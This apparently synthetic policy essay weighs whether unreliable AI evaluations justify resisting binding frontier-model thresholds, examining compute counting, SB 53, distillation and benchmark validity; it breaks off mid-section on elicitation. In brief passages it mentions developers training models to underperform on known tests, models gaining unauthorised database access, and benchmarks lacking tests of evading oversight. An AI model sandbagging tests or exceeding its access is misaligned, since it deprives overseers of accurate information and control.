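# Immature evaluation science as a sincere reason to resist binding AI thresholds

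## The argument and the terms it uses

Since 2023 the European Union, the US government and several US states have written rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A rule of this kind needs some way to pick out the models it covers. Most of the existing ones use a number: the quantity of arithmetic that a developer's computers performed to train the model. Some developers, elected officials and researchers object that this number is a poor guide to danger, that the tests of what a model can do are not much better, and that lawmakers should therefore hold off. This is the immaturity argument, the claim that AI evaluations and measures of AI risk are too unreliable to codify in binding law. Spelled out, it has five steps:

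1. A binding threshold needs a measure that tracks danger.
2. Training compute, the total number of operations that went into training a model, tracks danger poorly.
3. Capability evaluations, tests meant to show whether a model can perform a given kind of task, are not yet reliable.
4. A wrong line in law is costly and slow to repair.
5. So rules for frontier models should stay voluntary or flexible for now.

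A binding rule is a legal duty with a penalty for breach. A voluntary commitment has no such penalty, so the AI companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 risk embarrassment but not a fine if they ignore them.

People with very different stakes make the argument. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, made a version of it when he vetoed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He wrote that any California rule "must be based on empirical evidence and science", as Legal Dive reported. Developers tend to argue for flexibility. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules and commitments by the think tank CSIS, describes an industry that wants to keep making decisions that suit its own products and business models. Researchers supply much of the technical case. After the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report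 on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose draft drew more than 60 responses from academia, industry and civil society. Some respondents complained that third-party evaluation was immature and that the field lacked standards and a broader science of measurement. The report doesn't name them, and someone who holds this view of evaluation may still want a law.

Step 5 combines two different positions. "Voluntary" means no penalty, while "flexible" can mean a binding rule that can be changed quickly or one that leaves the details to the developer. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), argues from the premise that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track, and concludes in favor of mandated transparency, which is binding. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, is also both binding and flexible. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB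 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework, its own policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The developer chooses the capability thresholds, but must comply with its published framework or face civil penalties. Someone who wants regulation to stay flexible could therefore support or oppose SB 53.

### What a threshold does in law

A threshold is a stated line that brings a model or developer under a duty once it is crossed. In many areas of law, lawmakers pick a quantity, set a fixed value for it, and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds that value. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of US banks, which come under heavier Federal Reserve supervision once they hold $250 billion in assets, even though a bank does not suddenly become dangerous at that size.

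Crossing an AI threshold likewise doesn't ban a model or establish that it is dangerous. In the EU, it creates a presumption that a developer can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Michelle Lopes Maldonado explains in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. In California, it mostly triggers duties to publish and report. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that the state sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

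Any threshold also divides a continuous quantity. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model under SB 53 and one trained with 0.99 × 10^26 is not, though the two differ by about 2% in training compute and probably not at all in danger. All thresholds have this problem, and it makes the opening step of the immaturity argument less obvious than it looks. How closely the measure must track danger depends on what the threshold decides. It should track danger closely if it determines whether a company may sell its model, but it can be much cruder if it determines which companies' paperwork the state reads. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article broadly in favour of compute thresholds, defends them only in this cruder role, as a filter that triggers a closer look.

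The unit in these laws is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The laws count the total number of operations, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, and people often confuse the two. Even CSIS describes FLOPs as operations "per second". A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations, while ten thousand such chips would need about four months.

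### Compute, capability, revenue and use

Arithmetic is only one of the things to which a lawmaker can attach a duty.

A compute trigger depends on how much computation went into training. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP.

A capability trigger depends on what the model can do. A simple one would cover any model that scores above a set mark on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Capability triggers can be harder to draft than this example suggests. An early version of SB 1047 included a provision meant to cover models that matched the frontier with less compute. ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) called the provision largely unintelligible because the bill did not define terms such as "specific benchmark" and "similar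 general capability".

A revenue trigger depends on the size of the company. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A use trigger depends on what people do with the system. For example, a rule for software that screens job applicants would apply whatever the model's size. Newsom leaned toward this kind of trigger in 2024, when he criticized SB 1047 for not considering whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported.

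The choice among these affects when anyone can know who is covered. A developer can estimate training compute while it is still budgeting, but it can run capability evaluations only once it has a model to test, and it learns how people use the model only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that a government can hardly expect a developer to have taken care over training data if the developer discovers only after deployment that the rule applied to it. Compute can be harder for outsiders to check, however, because another laboratory may be able to repeat an evaluation, while verifying a compute figure may require the records of whoever ran the chips.

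The immaturity argument rests mostly on the difficulty of basing a threshold on either compute or capability. Compute is fairly easy to count, but it is a proxy, a stand-in for capability, which is harder to measure. A recital to the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes compute only as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Capability is much more closely related to the danger that worries lawmakers, but it is hard to find a measurement of it that everyone will accept. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds based on risk evaluations promising but leaves open which evaluations deserve trust.

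Thresholds based on revenue or use don't depend on evaluation science, since accountants can check a company's revenue and anyone can see that a program is sorting job applications. But neither revenue nor use describes the model itself. A small company can train a dangerous model, and a general-purpose model has no single use to regulate.

### The compute lines and their status

Three compute lines have shaped the debate.

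| Rule | Line | What crossing it brings | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; duties of model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reporting to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Basic transparency reports and incident reporting; a published safety framework and risk summaries if revenue also exceeds $500 million | In force |

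The European threshold took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, and was unchanged as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. In California, most of the duties apply only when a model exceeds the compute threshold and its developer exceeds the revenue threshold, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. President Biden's executive order is no longer in force, but New York and Illinois have both adopted its threshold of 10^26, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives uses it too.

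These rules also offer mixed evidence on whether a wrong threshold is slow to fix. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 about fifteen months after Biden issued it, as one item in a long list of revocations (Federal Register, 2025). The European Commission can change the EU figure by delegated act, a secondary measure, without reopening the AI Act itself. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, in December 2025, and by March 2026 amendments had removed two of its tests for which models it covered. California's process is slower. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

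A standard remedy for slow repair is to put a broad definition in the statute and have an agency write and update a more technical one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes regimes of this kind. The worry about slow repair is therefore strongest when a statute fixes a number that no agency can change, and weaker for the EU's arrangement. However, if a single official can change a threshold, that official can also remove it.

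The fourth step leaves out the risks of waiting. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that delays may leave society exposed to serious risks. The risks of delay are no longer hypothetical, since by their account models have already exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Waiting also doesn't produce the missing evidence by itself, because developers hold much of it. SB 53 is partly an attempt to make them disclose it. Someone who argues for waiting therefore needs a view on how the measurements will improve in the meantime and who will be able to see the results.

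### Three separate questions

The argument raises three separate questions: whether the science of AI measurement is immature, whether that would justify resisting binding rules, and whether the person making the argument believes it. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three. But a critic who shows that a company would profit from delay has not shown that the tests are fine, and a company that shows the tests are poor has not shown that its position is right or that it is being honest.

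*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts much of the argument's second and third steps without endorsing a purely voluntary regime. It accepts that training compute has limited power to predict risk, advises against using it alone, and acknowledges doubts about evaluations. It still favours mandatory incident reporting by developers, which is a binding rule.

A sincere objection is one that the speaker believes and would drop if somebody repaired the stated defect. A convenient objection is one that the speaker makes because it serves their interest, and would replace with another if somebody answered it. Knowing what a speaker stands to gain is not enough to tell the two apart. A developer that would save millions from a delay may sincerely believe that the benchmarks are bad, and an official with no financial stake may have chosen the same argument because it was the most polite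 way to refuse.

Whether an objection is sincere or merely convenient does not determine whether it is correct. A researcher who has watched one benchmark after another fail might sincerely conclude that no binding rule for frontier models could work. That conclusion overlooks a duty to report serious incidents, which does not need a benchmark. A lobbyist might talk about measurement because legislators like to hear about science, and switch to competition with China if that persuaded them more. Even so, the bill has a problem if its test cannot tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

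A legislator can't judge whether the tests are good from the objectors' motives, but those motives matter when deciding what to do about bad tests. Funding better evaluations can lead to a law that sincere objectors will accept, while insincere objectors will find a new objection even if the evaluations improve.

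## How a 10^26 compute trigger works and what it misses

Training compute is a good test case for the complaint about measurement because anyone can calculate it and its weaknesses are specific enough to quantify.

### Estimating training compute

Developers rarely publish the number of operations behind a model, so outsiders estimate it, usually with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

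Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments that developers split text into before training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. When the model predicts a token, the chip does two operations for each parameter: it multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. The chip then works backward through the network to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For these, the estimate counts only the parameters that each token uses, called active parameters.

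Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold of 10^26. Training the same model on 10% more tokens would put it over the threshold.

Another way to calculate the same number is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reached in practice. If 25,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second run for 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, and reach 40% of their peak, they perform 10^26 operations. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, assumes a price of $1.80 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a chip of about that speed, and calls the assumption optimistic. At that price the run costs about $125 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

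The two routes can give different results. On many chips, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the operations per second, and California's definition doesn't distinguish between the two formats. An outsider who knows which chips were used and when, but guesses the wrong number format, can be off by a factor of two.

### What goes into California's count

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. In the original run, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior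 more likely.

These additions matter for a model near the threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model is only 4 × 10^24 operations below it, about 4% of the model's pretraining compute. The table shows how the model's total changes with the counting rule, assuming that reinforcement learning uses 10% as much compute as pretraining and that generating artificial training text uses 25% as much.

| Operations included | Total | Above 10^26? |
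|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Pretraining, reinforcement learning and artificial training text | 1.30 × 10^26 | Yes |

SB 53 clearly requires counting the compute in the table's second row. Whether it also requires counting the third is debatable, because its definition doesn't mention synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another. The EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate this data and President Biden's executive order did not, according to a 2025 analysis that the research group Epoch AI wrote with policy staff at Google DeepMind. The 25% in the table is Epoch AI's estimate for Microsoft's phi-4, which it considers an extreme case.

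Reward models, the separate models that grade attempts during reinforcement learning, are another gap, since a laboratory may generate millions of answers to build one. Reinforcement learning itself also needs a counting rule. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. Generation is therefore a quarter of the total if a developer trains on every attempt once, but it can be most of the total if the developer discards most attempts. A natural reading of the statute counts both generation and training, but the statute gives no formula.

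No industry standard settles these questions. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run, and companies might find "creative ways" to keep their totals down. The vetoed SB 1047 did set a specific rule for fine-tuning, under which using more than 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model.

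SB 53 treats models built on another developer's model differently. A model's total compute includes the original training run, no matter who carried it out, but a developer counts as a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. This seems to exempt a startup that lightly fine-tunes someone else's very large model.

### The case for compute as a filter

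Heim made one of the fullest early cases for putting this number in law, and later expanded it with Leonie Koessler. The argument begins with scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between training compute and a model's loss, which is its error in predicting unseen text. More compute lowers loss, which generally makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if misused.

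The link between loss and particular abilities is looser. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute jumps like this to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. Either way, nobody can infer a specific danger from a specific number of operations, and the 10^26 threshold was never meant to do that. When Heim wrote in April 2024, no publicly known model had reached it. The threshold was roughly five times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, just above the most advanced models of the time, so it would apply to the next generation.

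The practical arguments for a compute trigger are stronger. Because a developer knows a training run's total compute in advance, it can secure its computers against theft during the run. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they could check a customer's figure without learning how the model works. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts students and small companies.

Compute is also hard to fake. A developer can train a model to do badly on a known test while leaving its real abilities intact, but a developer that cuts its training compute ends up with a worse model. Heim says this argument holds only for a given architecture and algorithm. That condition is reasonable on any one day, but architectures and algorithms change over three years, which causes most of the trouble with a fixed threshold.

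Heim, like the law journal article, concludes that compute should only trigger a closer look. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written the month after the SB 1047 veto, describes how this could work in two stages. Regulators would first require tests for dangerous capabilities only in models above the compute threshold, then restrict a model only on the basis of its results. Without the threshold, thousands of models with no realistic chance of failing these expensive tests would have to undergo them.

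The California Legislature seems to have had similar advantages in mind. When the state's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favor keeping some kind of numerical threshold, because compute does well on all three and capability tests currently do badly.

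The best-known early criticism of this approach was *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab. Hooker argued that the way governments were using compute thresholds was shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Small new models kept outperforming much larger ones released a year or two earlier. In 2024 this argument was mostly a forecast about the 10^26 line, since no known model had crossed it, but two years later there is more evidence.

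### Better algorithms

Better network designs, data and training methods keep reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. If that number falls by a factor of r every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now will take 10^26 / r^t operations after t years. The table uses two rates, a threefold fall each year and a halving every nine months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the second rate from earlier research.

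| Years later | Threefold fall each year | Halving every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

The last row roughly describes the present. President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023, and California adopted it two years later. At either rate, a capability that needed 10^26 operations when the order appeared would now need fewer than 10^25, which is below even the European threshold. A developer that uses 10^26 operations today gets a model that would have taken 16 to 27 times as much compute in 2023.

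The nine-month estimate predates the current models, and recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same private sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The logarithm of the models' perplexity, a standard way of expressing loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

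That is not an efficiency rate, since loss also falls when a developer spends more. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment from someone at METR who attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to getting more out of each operation. A threefold annual fall is therefore an assumption, and possibly a cautious one.

A single annual rate of progress also hides the fact that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a mixture-of-experts design might save 10% at 10^20 operations but make a run four times as efficient at 10^25. If real methods behave like this, progress measured at the largest laboratories overstates how quickly a small one will be able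 to afford a dangerous capability. The 10^26 threshold still becomes outdated, though perhaps more slowly for the developers with the smallest budgets.

One proposed fix is to count "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might then set its threshold at 10^26 operations at 2023 efficiency. But measuring the improvement in algorithms requires choosing a test, and there is no agreed choice, so this would bring back the disputes about evaluation that a plain count avoids.

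### Reasoning training

How much a training operation improves a model also depends on the kind of training. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, an OpenAI reasoning model that Epoch AI believes was developed from GPT-4o. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that using the same amount of compute for further pretraining would have changed the scores very little. Part of the gain comes from letting o1-high think for longer on each question rather than from the extra training.

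The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a cleaner example because it involves a single model. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

SB 53 counts those operations, but it gives them the same weight as any others. Training a model with a fifth more compute raises its total by a fifth, even if the extra training takes it from poor to good at mathematics. Developers have taken advantage of this gap between compute and capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A legal threshold between the two models' compute totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

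This problem may shrink as reinforcement learning grows. Epoch AI found that the compute used for reasoning training was increasing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, reinforcement learning that starts at 10% of pretraining compute catches up within half a year. It also yields little information for the compute it uses, since the model may work for a long time to earn a single grade. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less per hour of training this way than in pretraining. If further progress through reinforcement learning needs enormous amounts of compute, a law that counts that compute will catch it, but will still miss the early gains that need little.

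Replacing compute with pretraining loss would not solve this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories use loss to set common limits on their own progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but objects that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A limit on pretraining would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning. SB 53 weakens that incentive by including reinforcement learning in its compute count.

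### Compute after training

A model can become more capable after training ends without adding any operations to its training total. Users can let it reason for longer, ask it the same question many times and keep the best answer, or connect it to a web browser and a programming environment. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a general model a much better programmer by giving it tools and access to files.

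*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that enhancements after pretraining, including cheap fine-tuning, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. For the model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, that would be equivalent to using roughly 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27. The article suggests setting the threshold lower, as a safety buffer for later improvements. Allowing for a 30-fold gain would lower California's threshold to about 3 × 10^24, well below the EU's, and would cover many models of no particular concern.

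Lawmakers could try to count the compute that a model uses in operation, but that total grows with the number of users even if the model becomes no more capable. A chatbot that answers simple questions for hundreds of millions of people may use far more compute in operation than it took to train. The compute used on a single task is more closely related to capability, but the user often controls that amount, and the developer can't know it in advance.

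### Distilled and specialized models

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the text alone. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Meta distilled two of its Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth.

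Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run it to produce its probabilities, and train the student. Epoch AI finds that current policies typically count only the student's training. Training a student with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of the California threshold, regardless of the teacher's size. SB 53 also counts operations used to modify an earlier model, but a student is usually a new model, so the teacher's operations probably don't count.

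How much this matters depends on who owns the teacher model. If one company trains both models and the teacher is above the threshold, the company is already a frontier developer and the state has some information about what it does, although the student may not need its own transparency report. If a company instead distills a competitor's model, its own total compute may never come near 10^26.

Specialized models can be smaller still. When researchers used MegaSyn, a tool for designing drugs, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. These included known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took very little compute to train compared with language models.

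President Biden's order dealt with part of this problem by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. SB 53 has no equivalent. Its definition of a foundation model also requires broad training data and general-purpose output, so a narrow biology model would be outside the law at any size. To add a separate threshold, regulators would have to define how much biological data makes a model biological and find a way to check. Lowering the general threshold would not help much, because one low enough to reach these tools would also cover a large share of ordinary AI research.

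### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with no more than 10^26 operations, many of them with considerably fewer. He said these included some models that had pushed the frontier of capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish then clarified that the figure included post-training and reinforcement learning, which California also requires developers to count.

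If this is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under SB 53. That is a more serious problem for the threshold than the arithmetic about efficiency. A leading developer reports that some of its frontier models were below the threshold, while defenders of compute as a filter, including Epoch AI, have relied on the expectation that the most capable models would also use the most training compute.

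McCandlish's statement gave no total for any single model and no accounting method, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the figure includes compute used for synthetic data or a teacher model. It is also unclear how the figure accounts for a model that continues the training of an earlier one. California's method would include the earlier model's operations, but a different method could leave them out, which might determine whether a model close to the threshold crosses it.

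"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who writes often about the scale of training runs, notes that the statement is consistent with totals above 10^26 for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. For the smaller Opus 4 series, Nesov guesses about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 operations by the rule of thumb. Nesov's earlier guess was four times as high, at 3 × 10^26, and changed partly because of a different assumption about number format. Since a well-informed outsider can be wrong by a factor of four, applying a legal threshold depends heavily on the developer's own records.

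David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, put the frontier much higher. In November he objected to a proposed federal cutoff of 10^25, the level Anthropic favors, and put the leading models at roughly 10^27, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported. Both statements can be true if a few of the largest models are near 10^27 and many capable ones are below 10^26. A 10^26 threshold would then catch the largest models but would be little help in identifying which of the others deserve attention.

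### Expected capability or a fixed line

In June 2026, Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, disagreed about whether laws should use compute thresholds. Achiam called them bad policy and wanted duties to begin when a developer could reasonably expect its model to have a given capability. Shavit defended them because they protect small models from rules intended for large ones.

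Achiam's proposal addresses most of the failures above. A company that distills a powerful teacher model expects a powerful student model, whatever the operation count, and a company that builds a tool for designing toxins knows the tool's purpose. Developers can also forecast capability to some extent, since Kaplan writes that laboratories can use loss to predict a model's strength after pretraining. Courts have long considered reasonable expectations, as when they ask in negligence cases whether a harm was foreseeable, and a developer's training budget could be part of the evidence.

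A trigger based on expected capabilities is hard to apply before anything goes wrong. With a compute threshold, a regulator can tell a developer on the first day of training whether the rule applies. With expected capabilities, the regulator has to judge the developer's forecast, and the developer has a reason to keep its forecasts modest or avoid writing them down. Reinforcement learning also makes honest forecasting mistakes likely, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows. Some of the uncertainty that critics find in capability tests would remain and be harder to resolve, because the parties would be arguing about the result of a test that nobody had run yet.

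Shavit's defense is strongest for the thousands of developers far from the frontier. A university group that trains a model with 10^22 operations can show in one line that it is exempt, without a lawyer or an assessment of what its model might do. Transformer made much the same point in 2024. A law could keep this benefit and still address Achiam's concern about developers the threshold misses. It could exempt everyone below a low compute figure, cover everyone above a high one, and apply a test of expected capability to the developers in between. Small specialized models would still need a separate rule.

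### How quickly the line goes stale

How much the decay matters depends on what lawmakers want the threshold to track. A threshold meant to follow the frontier should rise as the largest developers spend more, while one meant to catch a fixed level of danger, such as real help in making a weapon, should fall as algorithms improve. A single threshold therefore cannot do both for long. SB 53 instructs the Department of Technology to keep the law's definition at the frontier, but the Legislature also found that models behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risks, and that these may need further legislation.

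Regular revision limits how outdated the threshold becomes. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year and a legislature updates the threshold annually, it is never more than about threefold out of date, which is tolerable for a filter that leads only to reports and tests. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the threshold can become tenfold out of date between annual updates, which is as large as the gap between California's threshold and the EU's. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would make up for about two years of progress at the threefold rate. It would also cover more developers, which Sacks objects to, though a revenue test like California's can reduce the number.

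Epoch AI observes that periodic updates to the threshold could account for improvements in pretraining algorithms if nothing else were changing, but that developers are also finding new uses for compute whose effects nobody can yet predict well. Regulators would have to address those uses with a supplement to the threshold, such as capability tests for models somewhat below it or a power to designate individual models, as the EU has. Abolishing the threshold would correct none of these errors. For example, a capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not covered by California's rules today, and it still would not be covered if the threshold were removed.

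## How reliably dangerous capabilities can be measured

Capability tests are the obvious supplement to a compute threshold because they could detect a dangerous model that took little computation to train. The third step of the immaturity argument is that these tests are too unreliable to base law on. But an evaluation has several stages, and evaluators can do some of them much more reliably than others. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model would help someone with no laboratory training make a dangerous virus. An evaluator has to define that harm, choose tasks that represent it, get the model to perform at its best, score the results, and infer from the score what would happen outside the test.

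### Defining the harm

The regulator's question leaves open details such as what the attacker already knows, how long they have, and how much help would count as dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the three main ways of testing whether people could misuse a model for weapons or cyberattacks. Automated tests give the model fixed tasks and need little human oversight. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to extract harmful help from the model. Human uplift trials compare how well people succeed with and without the model, and the difference is the "uplift".

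Each method assumes a different attacker. Red-teaming shows what a specialist could get out of the model, which may be far more than a novice could. An automated test involves no person, so it misses the weeks of mistakes and follow-up questions that would be part of a real attempt. The paper recommends that evaluators specify which attacker they are modeling, so that others can check the assumptions and compare results.

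Vague wording makes a threshold hard to apply even when the attacker is clear. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Two competent evaluators could look at successful attacks on three systems and disagree about whether three is "many", or whether the systems were hardened.

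### Choosing tasks that stand for it

Evaluators can't safely test whether a model helps someone make a dangerous virus, so they use stand-ins, such as exam questions on virology or laboratory work with a harmless virus. Construct validity is the degree to which such a test measures what its users say it measures. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is an inference about capability rather than a direct measurement of it. Someone who treats a high virology score as a sign of danger is assuming that novices are held back by a lack of knowledge, when the obstacle might be a lack of manual skill.

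A widely repeated finding about validity is that none of 194,955 benchmark questions covers the capabilities most relevant to losing control of an AI system. Caban (2026) repeats it in *Measurement Without Validity*, but it comes from Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*. They used a language model to sort the questions in six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and tested this method against 597 questions labeled by human experts. On average, the benchmarks devoted 61.6% of their relevant questions to hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact, and 31.2% to unreliable performance. They had no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

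The choice of benchmarks helps explain the zero. MMLU, an exam across 57 academic subjects, supplied 59% of the questions, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplied another 30%. The researchers' survey of industry practice found that OpenAI and Anthropic used biosecurity tests from an organization called SecureBio, but the six benchmarks did not include those tests. The study is good evidence that a law relying on the standard public benchmarks would overlook loss of control, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for it.

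Benchmarks for agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) have more basic faults. Caban cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of the ten popular benchmarks it examined. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline-booking test.

### Contaminated and exhausted tests

A test also loses value if its answers get into the training data, because the model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. This problem is called contamination. Prandi and colleagues cite the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI confirmed that the training data included material from two mathematics benchmarks.

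Benchmarks also stop being useful simply because models become good enough to get everything right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. We can't tell from the two scores whether the model had seen the older flaws in training or the newer ones were harder. Either way, a legal threshold of 90% on the original version would no longer have separated the best models from one another, and someone would have had to replace it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns regulators that a system could win approval with a good score on a test that has become too easy, while having quite different capabilities and risks from those the score suggests.

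Replacing outdated tests takes constant work. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026).

### Drawing out the model's best performance

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that an evaluator uses to get a model's best performance. It matters because scores depend heavily on how the evaluator asks. Jo and Wilson express this by adding terms to a standard formula from educational testing. In words, their version is:

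score on a question = ability + effect of phrasing + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

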